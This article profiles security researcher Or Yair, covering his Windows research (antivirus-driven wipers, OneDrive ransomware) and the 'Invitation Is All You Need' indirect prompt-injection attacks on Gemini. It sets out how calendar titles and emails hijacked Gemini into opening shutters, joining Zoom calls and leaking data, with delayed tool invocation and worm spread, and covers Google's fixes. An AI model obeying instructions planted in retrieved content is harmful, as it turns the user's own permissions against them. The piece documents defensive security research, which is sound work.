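# Or Yair and the "Invitation Is All You Need" attacks on Google's Gemini

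## Or Yair's earlier work and how prompt injection works (2022 to 2025)

Or Yair is a security researcher who leads the research team at SafeBreach, a company whose software tests its customers' defences with simulated attacks. In 2025, with the academics Ben Nassi and Stav Cohen, he showed that a calendar invitation or an email could take over Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and make it open the windows of a house or start a video call. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) calls such attacks promptware, meaning prompts that behave like malware. Yair published a second attack on Gemini, which used message notifications, in SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026). Both attacks depend on prompt injection, a weakness of software built on language models. Yair worked on the internals of Microsoft Windows before he turned to prompt injection.

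### Windows research at SafeBreach

Yair began his career in the Israeli army. In *Aikido*, the slides for a talk at Black Hat Europe in December 2022, he said he was 23 and had five years of experience, the last two on Windows. He had also worked on Linux, embedded devices and some Android. By April 2024 he was introducing himself to audiences as SafeBreach's research team lead.

The Aikido project started from wipers, malware that destroys the data on a computer. A wiper normally needs administrator rights, and it can be detected because it has to open and overwrite the files itself. Yair wondered whether a program already on the machine could do the erasing. Antivirus programs and their corporate equivalents, endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, were good candidates because they can delete any file regardless of its permissions, since any file might be malicious. An ordinary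 user can also trigger a deletion by saving a suspicious-looking file. Yair found a way to redirect that deletion to a different file from the one the product had flagged. The resulting wiper ran with an ordinary user's permissions and could remove system files, leaving a computer unable to start.

According to his 2022 report for SafeBreach, Yair tested 11 products and found six vulnerable: two from Microsoft, two from Gen (Avast and AVG), and one each from Trend Micro and SentinelOne. (*Next-Gen*, an Infosecurity Magazine interview with him, gives the number tested as seven, but the slides list all 11 by name.) With the two Microsoft products he could delete only whole directories, but that limit hardly matters for a wiper. Microsoft, Trend Micro and Gen released fixes. SentinelOne sent Yair a corrected version to test but gave him no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The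 other five products may also be vulnerable, since Yair said only that he had been unable to bring them into the state the attack needed. He expected that more products were vulnerable.

DoubleDrive, which Yair presented at Black Hat USA in August 2023, did something similar with ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. It used OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage client, to encrypt the files. OneDrive comes with Windows, and Microsoft recommends it as a protection against ransomware. It keeps local files identical to their copies in the cloud. An attacker who has gained access to the computer and used it to take control of the victim's OneDrive account can therefore encrypt the cloud copies from elsewhere, and OneDrive will replace the local files with the encrypted versions. Yair reported in SafeBreach's *One Drive, Double Agent* (2023) that none of the five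 EDR products he tested detected or stopped the attack.

The vendors' responses varied. Microsoft stopped OneDrive from writing the account's access token into its log files, where Yair had found it. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and Palo Alto Networks each announced or shipped changes. SentinelOne did not answer directly, and the bug-reporting service that handles its submissions saw no security implications. *One Drive. Double Agent* also reported that Microsoft had not fixed a gap in its own ransomware protection that let OneDrive alter protected folders. Yair concluded that "no process should be trusted by default," even one that Microsoft wrote. *DoubleDrive*, a later version of the project that he presented at the TROOPERS conference, extended the work to Google Drive.

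MagicDot (2024) started from the way Windows translates a file path from its everyday format into its internal one. The translation drops certain trailing dots and spaces, so two different names can end up pointing to the same file. Specialists had known this for years, and Microsoft had left it alone to keep old software working. Yair set out to show that this apparently harmless fault could be dangerous. His account for SafeBreach describes one flaw that let a malicious archive run code on a victim's computer, two that let a user change or delete files without permission, and a way to crash Process Explorer, a Microsoft tool for inspecting running programs. It also describes several ways for an ordinary user to hide files and programs, which specialists generally thought required administrator rights. Microsoft fixed the archive flaw, the crash and one of the two permission flaws, but postponed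 fixing the other, which allowed deletion. It left the path translation unchanged and declined to treat the hiding techniques as vulnerabilities, saying that they cross no security boundary.

In 2024 Yair also presented work on Quick Share, Google's application for sending files between nearby devices. He and his SafeBreach colleague Shmuel Cohen found ten flaws in it and combined five of them into an attack that ran code on Windows computers. After Google fixed the flaws, the researchers checked the fixes and found that two were inadequate. One was for the most serious flaw, which let a stranger put a file on somebody's device without approval. Google's fix still let the file arrive and deleted it afterwards, and the researchers found a way to make a file survive the deletion. Google then fixed both flaws again. In *An Update on QuickShell*, Yair (2025) concluded that vendors should "address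 the real root cause" of a flaw, which here was that the unapproved file reached the disk at all.

In August 2025, the month of the Gemini presentation, Yair and fellow SafeBreach researcher Shahak Morag presented denial-of-service attacks, which crash or overload a computer, at the DEF CON conference. Their main target was the domain controller, the server that handles logins and access rights for an organisation's Windows network. Yair and Morag (2025) explain in *Win-DoS Epidemic* that if the domain controller fails, people cannot log in and work stops. They found four flaws, and Help Net Security's *Win-DDoS* reported that an attacker could use three of them remotely without an account. Microsoft patched the flaws in April, June and July 2025. One of the four also let an attacker make domain controllers on the public internet flood a chosen victim with traffic. The researchers told The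 Hacker News (2025) that an attacker could harness tens of thousands of these servers.

The part of Yair's Windows work that carries over most directly to AI assistants is turning a trusted component against its owner. Computer scientists call such a component a confused deputy, meaning that it holds permissions and somebody who lacks them can steer how it uses them. Aikido is a textbook case. DoubleDrive is close to one, although the attacker benefits less from OneDrive's permissions, which are only those of the current user, than from its exemption from suspicion. The other projects fit less well. Two of the MagicDot flaws make Windows act on the wrong files when an administrator deletes or restores a folder, but the hiding techniques only cause Windows to report false information, without using anyone's authority. Crashing a server involves no deputy. The flooding attack does, but its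 victim is a third party rather than the server's owner. Quick Share's worst flaw was a missing check. Yair's conference biography says that he enjoys contradicting assumptions, which probably describes the whole list better.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to produce text, and developers can set it up to call other software. An AI assistant is a product in which an LLM reads a user's data and acts through connected services. Nassi and colleagues describe Gemini as having a main LLM, called the orchestrator, that responds to the user, plans the task and calls agents. Each agent handles one service, such as Calendar, Gmail or Google Home, and has tools that each perform a single action, such as deleting an event.

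What an LLM does next depends on its context, which is all the text it is given at that moment. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and anything the assistant has just fetched, such as an email or a web page. These come from people with very different authority to give instructions, but the LLM receives them as one sequence of text. It has to infer from wording and position whether a sentence is an instruction to follow or text to report on.

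SQL injection is a related problem in older software. An attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address, and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately. LLMs have no equally firm separation, because their instructions and data are both ordinary language. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, and can train the model to ignore instructions inside it. These measures make the model less likely to follow those instructions, but they don't guarantee that it won't.

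Suppose a shop hides a sentence on its web page for a kettle by writing it in white on a white background. The sentence tells any program that summarises the page to call this the best kettle on the market. When a customer asks an assistant for a summary, the assistant fetches the page, and its context then contains both the customer's request and the shop's sentence. If the LLM treats the sentence as an instruction, the customer gets an advertisement and takes it for a neutral summary. The shop can do this just by writing text that the assistant will read, without access to the customer's account or device.

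In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that the assistant reads for its user. In direct prompt injection, the person typing into the chat is the attacker, and the target is usually the company behind the product, as when somebody talks a shop's chatbot into a discount. The difference matters for defence because a company can treat its users' messages with suspicion, but in the indirect case the user is the victim and has made a reasonable request.

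The harm depends on which tools the assistant can use. An assistant that can only write summaries can at worst write a misleading one. If it can also send email or unlock a door, the outsider's sentence may trigger those actions with the user's permissions, making the assistant a confused deputy.

### From indirect injection to promptware

The term "indirect prompt injection" comes from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker typed the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, anyone who can write that text can try to control the model, and they compared processing such text to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves with GPT-4. In one case, invisible text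 on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser. These individual demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked. Greshake and colleagues also anticipated personal assistants that would read malicious emails and act on them, and injected prompts that would spread from one email program to the next like a computer worm.

A year later, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built such a worm, which they described in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). The worm, Morris II, exploits the AI component of an application and spreads to other applications connected to it. It is a prompt that causes the model to repeat the prompt in its own output. An email assistant stores an incoming message containing the prompt, later retrieves it as background for a reply, and copies the prompt into that reply along with private information from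 the victim's mailbox. The recipient's assistant then does the same.

The researchers tested the worm in a controlled setting, on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same analysis cautions that "zero-click", a phrase in the worm paper's subtitle, means only that the recipient need not open or click anything. The assistant must still store, retrieve and process the message without being asked. The experiment shows that a worm of this kind can work, but nobody had observed one spreading on public email systems.

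Cohen, Bitton and Nassi introduced the word "promptware" in a second 2024 paper, *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*. A table of cases in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) dates this work to August 2024 and lists its outcomes as denial of service and changes to an application's database. The prompt may be text, an image or a sound. Promptware reaches the model by direct or indirect injection, like any other malicious prompt, so it is not a separate technical mechanism. The word adds a way of analysing the attack by the stages familiar from malware: how it gets in, whether it persists, where it spreads and what it does at the end.

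The other ingredient came from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red. While testing Google Bard (later renamed Gemini) in November 2023, he noticed that it already had a defence against indirect injection. After the assistant had read untrusted material, it would not open the user's email or documents in the same turn, though it would still call less sensitive services, such as flight and hotel search. The defence lasted only for that turn, but the untrusted text stayed in the context. Rehberger therefore planted an instruction that took effect only after the user's next message, when the assistant could use the protected services again. In the demonstration, an email caused the assistant to fetch a document about cats from the user's Google Drive.

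This technique is called delayed tool invocation. Rehberger reported it to Google in November 2023 and published it in February 2024 in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He rated the immediate danger as limited because Google had closed the known route for sending retrieved data to an attacker, and Gemini's extensions could read data but not yet change it or take actions. He warned that the impact would be high if an extension could do either. A year later, in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, on the same blog, he used the technique to alter what Gemini stored about a user. Yair credits Rehberger with the method, which Yair, Nassi and Cohen later used against Gemini.

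Nassi and Cohen brought the concept of promptware and experience building a working worm to the collaboration. Nassi earned his doctorate at Ben-Gurion University, did postdoctoral work at Cornell Tech and joined the Tel Aviv University faculty in 2025; he has also sat on Black Hat's board for its Asian and European conferences since 2022, according to the biography for his talk *From prompt injection to Promptware* (2025). Cohen, of the Technion in Haifa, was first author of both 2024 papers. Their worm had run only in a controlled email system, while Yair had experience with finished products that millions of people already used and with the vendors, including Google, that had to repair them.

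## The calendar-invitation attacks on Gemini (presented August 2025)

Yair, Nassi and Cohen presented their attacks on Gemini at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, and again at DEF CON on 10 August. They attacked three products: Gemini on the web, the Gemini phone app, and Google Assistant, Google's older voice assistant, which by then ran on Gemini. On their project page, they say they wanted to change the common view among security professionals that attacks on AI products are impractical. Many held this view because academic researchers had spent a decade mostly fooling image-recognition systems with tiny changes to pictures, which usually required full access to the model, expensive hardware and expert knowledge. The three researchers set out to take over a finished product with a few sentences of English in a meeting title.

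### Gemini's orchestrator, agents and memory

Google had placed two restrictions on how Gemini's orchestrator worked with its agents. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the Calendar agent could not start the Google Home agent, which controls lights, heating and other household devices. Each agent also worked in a private context and passed only its output back to the orchestrator, so the Google Home agent had no access to what the Calendar agent had read. The researchers describe both restrictions as guardrails against the kind of attack they were attempting.

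Gemini's short-term memory was the context of the current conversation, which disappeared when the session ended. Its long-term memory, called Saved Info, held facts about the user that Gemini carried into every later conversation.

Gemini ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the time, and Google has since replaced both. Google Cloud retired the last version of 1.5 Pro from its developer service on 24 September 2025 and set 1 June 2026 as the retirement date for 2.0 Flash. A later Google Cloud model list includes Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Outsiders can therefore no longer repeat the 2025 tests on the original models.

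### What the attacker needed

In the researchers' threat model, the attacker knows the victim's email address and can send them an invitation or an email, or share a file with them. The attacker has no access to the victim's account or devices and no training in machine learning. The victim is a private individual who uses Gemini for everyday tasks, such as checking appointments and turning on the heating, and who at some point asks it about events, emails or files.

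The researchers imagined that the attacker might be a burglar, a marketer, an obsessive fan, or a boss or spouse who wants to know where the victim is. Some of these people already know the victim, which helps because a calendar, depending on its settings, may not automatically show an invitation from a stranger.

Security researchers often classify attacks by how many clicks they need from the victim. Yair and his colleagues called theirs a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to ask a question, but probably asks it several times a day anyway. The label understates a little what the attack requires, since most of the demonstrations needed a second message from the user in the same conversation, and some needed that message to be of a particular kind.

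### From the invitation to the windows

The smart-home demonstrations took place in an apartment in Tel Aviv. The researchers sent a calendar invitation and used its title to tell Gemini to open the apartment's windows through Google Home, but only after the user gave the sort of polite reply that often ends an exchange. The event had no effect until Gemini read it from the calendar. Cohen said that the team wrote all its injected text in plain English, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025).

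The user then asked Gemini about the week's events. The orchestrator started the Calendar agent, which fetched the events and returned their titles, including the attacker's. The agent was working correctly, since a user who asks about meetings wants to know their titles. But the titles went into the orchestrator's context, which now held the attacker's instruction alongside the user's question. The researchers call such a context poisoned. Gemini answered the question without opening the windows.

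When the user replied politely, the orchestrator processed the conversation again, with the attacker's instruction still in it. The reply met the instruction's condition, so the orchestrator started the Google Home agent and passed it the command. The agent already had the user's permission to operate the household's devices, and the command arrived as an ordinary request from the only component allowed to send it requests, so the agent carried it out.

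Wired describes smart shutters rolling up over four windows in the living room and kitchen, so "opening the windows" in this apartment seems to have meant raising the shutters. This matters for the burglary the researchers had in mind, because a raised shutter exposes a room to view but leaves the glass in place. In a home with motorised windows, the same command could open the windows themselves. The researchers told Wired they believed theirs was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

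### Why separating the agents did not stop the attack

Both of Google's restrictions held during the attack. The orchestrator started the Google Home agent, as the rule required, and that agent never shared a context with the Calendar agent or saw the invitation. The Calendar agent read the invitation and had no control over the windows, but it sent text to the orchestrator. The orchestrator could then command the Google Home agent, which did control the windows, so the attacker only had to influence the orchestrator. The restrictions limited which component could issue a command, regardless of whose text had prompted it.

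Google had a defence against the simplest version of this attack. Yair later wrote for SafeBreach that it prevented an injected instruction from immediately starting an unrelated agent. The researchers therefore had to make the instruction in the invitation wait for another message, using Rehberger's technique of delayed tool invocation.

*The Promptware Kill Chain*, which Nassi co-wrote, explains the delay in terms of a design called plan-then-execute. An assistant built this way chooses its steps before it reads outside material, so that material cannot add a step. If the user asks for a list of events, the assistant plans only to fetch and report them, and it does not act on an instruction to open a window. But when the user's next message starts a new plan, the outside text is still in the context.

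The orchestrator needed the titles to answer the question, so withholding them would not have been practical. A more promising approach is to track when outside text has entered the conversation and restrict what the assistant can do from then on. Rehberger had recommended this on Embrace The Red in early 2025, proposing that the user confirm every sensitive action after that point. This is less convenient, because a user who checked the calendar and then asked for the lights to go on would have to confirm the second request, even if every event was genuine.

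### Five classes of attack

The researchers sorted their attacks into five classes, according to what the injected text reaches after it enters the conversation.

The first class, short-term context poisoning, changes only what the assistant tells the user. In one test, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by a stream of abuse, including a wish that the listener would die. In another, Gemini responded to a polite message by recommending an investment in a Kickstarter project, with a link. These effects end with the session, and the researchers call them transient. But the invitation stays in the calendar and can poison a new conversation whenever Gemini fetches it again, which *The Promptware Kill Chain* counts as a form of persistence. Short-term poisoning is also the first step in the other four classes.

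Long-term memory poisoning adds false entries to Saved Info, which affect later conversations even if Gemini does not read the original text again. The evidence for this class comes from Rehberger, who had Gemini summarise a document about Albert Einstein and then answered a question at the end of the summary. Gemini saved that Rehberger was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat, and displayed a notice that it had saved something. Yair and his colleagues included the class for completeness and did not demonstrate it. Yair said in 2026 that the team had been unable to change Gemini's long-term memory with delayed tool invocation, and that he suspected Google protected it with a stricter check. Google may have added that check after Rehberger's test, or Rehberger's method may have differed from the team's in a way that mattered.

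In tool misuse, an attacker uses an agent's tools to harm the user whose request started the agent. The Calendar agent could read, create and delete events. When the user asked Gemini to read out the week's events, an instruction in one event's title made the agent delete another event at random. The researchers used the same method to add events. These attacks needed only one agent, so a rule about which agents may start others would not stop them. They worked because a request to read the calendar brought outside text into a conversation in which Gemini could also change the calendar.

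In automatic agent invocation, one agent retrieves the attacker's text and a different agent takes the harmful action. The window attack is of this type, as are two other smart-home attacks, which turned on the boiler and controlled the lights. An owner at home could quickly reverse any of these. The researchers were more concerned about an owner who was away, because a boiler might run for hours or days before anyone noticed.

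The last class, automatic app invocation, reaches programs outside Gemini. On Android phones, Gemini had a Utilities agent that could open web addresses and other applications. The researchers used it in several ways:

- They opened a web page that started downloading a file to the phone.
- They estimated the user's location from the internet address that the phone's browser revealed when it contacted their server. Such addresses usually give only an approximate location.
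- They opened Zoom and joined a meeting of their own, so that the phone streamed video of the user to them. They did this with an invitation and also with an email.
- They leaked the titles of six meetings, and in a separate test the subject line of an email.

In the leaks, Gemini wrote private text into a web address on a server that the researchers controlled, and the browser sent the text to that server when it opened the address. The researchers describe one of these tests as exfiltrating a user's emails, but the server received a subject line, and they did not show the body of a message leaving the account. A subject line can still reveal sensitive information, such as a diagnosis or a job offer.

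### Lateral movement on the phone

In a network intrusion, lateral movement means going from the first computer an attacker controls to others it can reach. The researchers applied the term to movement within a single phone. Text entering through the Calendar agent triggered actions by the Google Home agent, and text entering Gemini triggered actions by Zoom or the browser.

The second of these movements increases what an attacker can do. Gemini's own agents might have no way to stream video, but Zoom has permission to use the camera, and Gemini has permission to open Zoom. The attacker can therefore use permissions that the user granted to a different application for a different purpose. This also makes it difficult to judge an assistant's risk from its own permissions, because the risk also depends on the other applications on the phone.

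This class depended on Android because Android let Gemini and Google Assistant open other applications. The researchers could also inject text into the iPhone version of Gemini, but they claimed only that applications could be opened automatically on Android. In the abstract for the DEF CON talk, Nassi and colleagues call the movement between applications "inter-device". Their paper's term, "on-device", is more accurate because the applications were on the same phone as the assistant. It also distinguishes these attacks from the Morris II worm, which spread between different users' assistants.

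*The Promptware Kill Chain* divides an attack into seven stages and identifies five of them in the calendar attacks: entry, getting past the assistant's restrictions, persistence, lateral movement and the final harm. The researchers did not need the other two. They already knew which agents Gemini had, so the injected text did not need to discover them, and they wrote all its instructions in advance instead of sending new ones during the attack.

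### What the researchers showed and what they argued

The researchers' paper reports 14 demonstrated scenarios. The DEF CON abstract and Expert Insights' report on the Black Hat talk, *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, both give 15. The difference may come from the Zoom attack, which has two versions, one beginning with an invitation and the other with an email.

According to the paper's descriptions, the team carried out 11 of the 14 attacks. The other three, phishing, disinformation and a worm, are missing from the summary of outcomes on the project page by Nassi and colleagues.

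The researchers inferred from the Kickstarter test that Gemini could be used for phishing. If Gemini will show a link chosen by an outsider, it can presumably show one to a page that steals passwords. That is a small step technically, but phishing succeeds only if the victim enters the password. The researchers argued that people would trust a link from Google's assistant more than one in a text message, which is plausible, but they did not test this on anyone.

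The case for the disinformation attack relies on Rehberger's changes to Saved Info. The team's own attempt with long-term memory failed, so it is less certain that the attack was still possible in 2025.

The worm is the largest extrapolation. It would collect the addresses of the victim's contacts from leaked emails, send them to the attacker's server and email each contact the same injected text. The team had shown that an attacker could get a subject line out of the account, but had not shown Gemini extracting a list of contacts or a second person's assistant continuing the attack. Morris II had done something similar, but not in Gemini.

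The researchers also warned of two kinds of attack they had not tried. One would place injected text somewhere public, such as in the name of a restaurant on Google Maps, and affect any user whose assistant read it. The other would target assistants that process incoming messages automatically, for example to summarise notifications, so the victim would not have to ask the assistant anything.

For the 11 scenarios they did carry out, the team worked on its own accounts and recorded videos of the results. The videos are good evidence that the attacks were possible on products the public was using. Because the team used its own accounts, no unsuspecting person took part. The users knew what to ask and how to reply, and had no reason to be suspicious if strange text appeared in Gemini's answer.

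The paper reports no success rates. An LLM can respond differently to the same text, so a video of a successful attack does not show how often the attack works. The paper also does not state how many wordings failed before one succeeded, or whether a crowded calendar or a longer conversation made the attack less reliable. It presents most of the scenarios with only one of the three products, so it is unclear how many would have worked on all three.

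How much this matters depends on the attacker. A spammer who sends a million invitations can profit even if very few work, since each costs almost nothing to send. The burglar in the researchers' threat model needs one particular household's windows to open at a useful time. For that to happen, the victim must ask the right question and give a suitable reply while the burglar is nearby, and the orchestrator must follow the instruction. The researchers presented their attacks as targeted, the kind for which a success rate would have been most informative.

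## Risk ratings, Google's fixes and the public response (February to September 2025)

The researchers had no success rates, so they judged each attack's likelihood by how easy it would be to attempt. They combined this with an estimate of the harm and concluded that 73% of the threats they analysed posed a high to critical risk to Gemini's users. By the time they published that figure, Google had spent several months working on fixes.

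### How the researchers rated each attack

Nassi and colleagues rated the risks using a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a procedure for deciding which security threats to deal with first. They adapted theirs from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. A remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee in 2015 had helped change how people thought about the security of connected cars, and the researchers hoped their paper would do the same for LLM applications.

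"Invitation Is All You Need" rates the impact of each threat from negligible to critical in four categories (financial, operational, safety and privacy) and takes the highest rating as the overall impact. A financial loss is minor below $100 and critical above $10,000. An operational harm is minor if the user can easily undo it, for example by turning off a light, and critical if the user loses a capability altogether, for example through an account takeover. A safety harm is critical if it is life-threatening. Critical privacy harms include leaked emails and passwords, and live recordings of the user.

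Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Four scores cover the equipment, expertise, prior knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs. The other two cover how often the attack is possible (the window of opportunity) and how much the user has to do. An attack is very likely if the average is at least 2.4, likely from 1.8, moderately likely from 1.2 and unlikely from 0.6. A matrix then combines impact and likelihood into a risk level.

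For the attack on the windows, the researchers gave equipment a 3, because a laptop is enough, and expertise a 2, for an attacker with the skills of a computing graduate. The attacker can send an invitation at any time (3), has to know the victim's email address (2) and can prepare in less than a day (3). The user only has to do something routine, such as asking about the week's events (2). The average is therefore:

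(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

This makes the attack very likely. The researchers rated its financial impact negligible and its operational impact minor. They rated the safety impact severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact critical because somebody could photograph the user at home. The privacy rating determines the overall impact, so the matrix gives a critical risk. In the Tel Aviv apartment, where the attack raised the shutters, a loss of privacy was also more realistic than a burglary.

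Every other threat received the same likelihood rating except phishing, which works only if the victim types in a password or card number. That reduced its score for user interaction to 0 and its likelihood to likely. The differences in risk between the other threats come entirely from their impact:

| Threat | Overall impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom video, opening the windows, leaking emails, worm | Critical | Critical |
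| Phishing | Critical | Very high |
| Leaking meeting titles | Severe | Very high |
| Abusive speech, boiler, lights, locating the user | Moderate | High |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Minor | Medium |
| Disinformation | Negligible | Low |

### The 73% figure

Ten of the 14 threats in this list are rated high or above, which is 71%, slightly below the paper's headline figure of 73%. The researchers may have counted the rows of their summary table instead, where the two versions of the Zoom attack have a row each. Eleven of those 15 rows are rated high or above, which is 73%, and 15 is also the count in Nassi and colleagues' DEF CON abstract. The 11 threats that the team carried out themselves also give 73%, since eight of them are rated high or above.

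There are other small inconsistencies. The text describes the impact of disinformation as minor, which would make its risk medium, but the table lists the impact as negligible. The table also appears to give downloading a file a moderate safety impact but only a minor overall impact. The highest rating is supposed to count, which would make the download a high risk too.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote the scales with these attacks in mind. Their definition of a severe safety impact uses an opened apartment window as its example, and their definition of a moderate one mentions the boiler and the lights. Those definitions determined the ratings. Someone who considered a boiler left on a nuisance rather than a danger would have written a different scale and found fewer high risks.

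Taking a point off any one of the six likelihood scores would lower the window attack's average to 2.33 and its risk from critical to very high. But the headline figure for threats rated high or above would stay the same, because the matrix rates the risk of any likely attack with a moderate or greater impact as at least high.

"Very likely" is also a misleading label, because none of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the injected text or how many people want to attack a particular household. The paper's heading for this part of the method is "Likelihood/Practicality", and "practicality" is the better word. The ratings support the claim that somebody with ordinary skills could try these attacks with few resources, but they don't measure how many users an attacker would harm.

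### Disclosure to Google

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. They sent a detailed report and videos, and asked a few Google employees to pass the matter to the right people. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes, and the researchers agreed. The two sides met by video call on 6 March.

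On 13 June Google described its defences in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). In the post, Google thanked Nassi, Cohen and Yair among other researchers and mentioned calendar invitations as one place where an attacker might hide instructions, but did not describe their attacks. On 26 June Google asked the researchers to include a statement in their paper. They presented their work publicly in early August, more than five months after reporting it to Google. Expert Insights reported that Google had paid the team a bounty.

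According to the paper, the defences in Google's June post either did not work or were not yet in place when the team ran its tests. Google said in its statement that the report had led it to speed up work already in progress.

### What Google changed

Google's statement names three main fixes, which act at different points in an attack.

**User confirmation** comes last, just before Gemini acts. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini shows the three it finds and waits for approval before deleting them. Google said it had extended confirmation requests to risky operations involving Workspace data (from services such as Gmail and Calendar), other applications and household devices. In the window attack, the injected instruction could still reach the orchestrator, but the windows would stay closed unless the user agreed to open them.

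This is probably the most dependable of the three because it does not require Gemini to recognise an attack. However, it relies on users reading what they approve, and people who see many such requests may stop reading them. It also does not prevent false or abusive answers, which involve no action to confirm.

**Link screening** is meant to prevent phishing and leaks through web addresses. Gemini checks links using Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites, and replaces suspicious links in its answers with a note that they were removed. Google also said that Gemini does not display images from outside addresses. Loading an image means contacting the server that holds it, so an attacker could otherwise use the image's address to carry private text out of the account. Screening works best against sites that already have a bad reputation, and an attacker's new server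 may not have one yet. Google mentioned "Trust Level Policies" for links in its statement, which might address this, but did not explain them there.

**Content classifiers**, which act earliest, are separate models that check the emails, files and other material Gemini retrieves for malicious instructions. If they find one in one of several emails, Gemini ignores that email and answers from the others. If everything it retrieved is suspect, it gives no answer. A classifier can in principle stop all five classes of attack, because they all begin with outside text entering the conversation. But it has to detect the instruction, which can be phrased in endless ways. Google was still rolling the classifiers out in mid-June, and described them as deployed in its statement later that month.

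According to the June post, Gemini also surrounds retrieved text with reminders to the LLM to keep to the user's task, and it notifies users when it has blocked something. Google had also trained the newer Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks.

Google said it had tested the fixes by rerunning the researchers' prompts along with many variations. It published no figures, so outsiders could not tell how many variations it had tried or whether any had succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Attackers can hijack Google Gemini with a simple prompt*, Google also said the defences were active in all Gemini applications. Yair later confirmed part of Google's claim, writing for SafeBreach that the original delayed technique failed every time he tried it, but he then found a way around the new defences.

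### What the researchers proposed

The researchers also recommended user confirmation, but they wanted it to depend on where the text came from. Under a rule they call control flow integrity, once a tool has brought in outside material, the assistant would need the user's approval to start other agents or change its long-term memory. Rehberger had made a similar recommendation earlier that year. Google's description of its own system mentions the risk of the action but not the source of the instruction.

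Another proposal, which the researchers call A/B testing, was to process each request twice, once with the outside material and once without it. If the assistant would list events in one case and open a window in the other, the material must have caused the difference, and the assistant should ask the user. This would catch the window attack however the attacker phrased the instruction. But it would also interrupt many legitimate requests, because users often want outside material to affect what the assistant does. For example, if a user asks Gemini to add the dates in an email to the calendar, its actions will differ with and without the email. Processing everything twice would also take more computing power.

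For screening text, they preferred fixed rules, such as a list of offensive words and a check for attempts to call an agent. They argued that these rules are easier to build than classifiers and harder to trick with specially written prompts. That may be true of prompts designed to confuse a machine-learning model, but an attacker can often avoid a word list by choosing different words.

The other two defences in their assessment were context isolation and limits on chaining (using several agents or tools in response to one message). The window attack had worked even though Gemini already had a version of both. The new element was a confirmation whenever an agent used a second tool in the same turn. This would not necessarily stop delayed attacks, which spread their actions over several turns.

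The researchers then recalculated the likelihood of an attack on an assistant with all five defences. They assumed that the attacker would now need doctoral-level skills in AI (1), a cluster of specialised processors (1), inside knowledge of the defences (0) and months of preparation (0). The window of opportunity and the user's part would not change:

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

This makes the attack unlikely, which lowers its risk rating in the matrix from critical to medium. None of the 14 threats would then be rated above medium.

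The researchers did not build or test this combination of defences, so the result depends on their assumption about the attacker. It is also very close to the boundary between two likelihood levels. If preparation took three weeks instead of several months, the average would be 1.33, the attack would be moderately likely, and the six threats that had fallen to medium would return to high. The researchers gave every class of attack the same score, although they say that only one of the five defences helps against tool misuse, while all five help against attacks that start another agent.

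The researchers' estimate of the remaining risk assumes that good defences would make such resources necessary. This is also odd because they had set out to disprove the belief that attacks on AI products need them. Yair's own experience suggests otherwise. He got past Google's fixes by trial and error and reported the result on 17 August, less than two weeks after the Black Hat talk. This is a reason to doubt the figure, though it does not refute it, since Google had not adopted exactly the defences in the calculation.

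### Disagreements with Google

In a statement that Nassi and colleagues also published on their project page, Google said the paper described "theoretical" techniques and scenarios. The paper's subtitle calls the attacks "practical and dangerous", and the researchers had filmed them on products the public was using.

The word is a poor description of 11 of the 14 scenarios, and it fits badly with the rest of the statement, in which Google says it fixed the issues and reran the researchers' prompts to check. It is fair for the other three (phishing, disinformation and the worm), which the team argued were possible but did not carry out. Google may also have meant that no criminal was known to have used the attacks.

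Google and the researchers also disagreed about the calendar tests. According to Wired, Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management for Google Workspace, objected that these relied on changed default settings for invitations. The researchers answered that their attacks had also worked through email subjects and document titles.

Their paper supports this answer for email, since one version of the Zoom attack and the leak of a subject line both began with an email. The evidence for documents is less clear, because the summary table lists a Google document as the starting point for several attacks that, according to the text, began with an invitation. All three smart-home attacks, which attracted the most attention, used the calendar.

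How much Wen's objection matters depends on Google Calendar's default setting at the time. Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. Chrome Unboxed reported that when Google introduced the known-sender option in July 2022, the default was still to show invitations from everyone. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders* says that by September 2026 the default was to add invitations automatically only from people the user had dealt with before. If Google had already made that change by early 2025, a stranger's invitation would not have been added to most calendars automatically.

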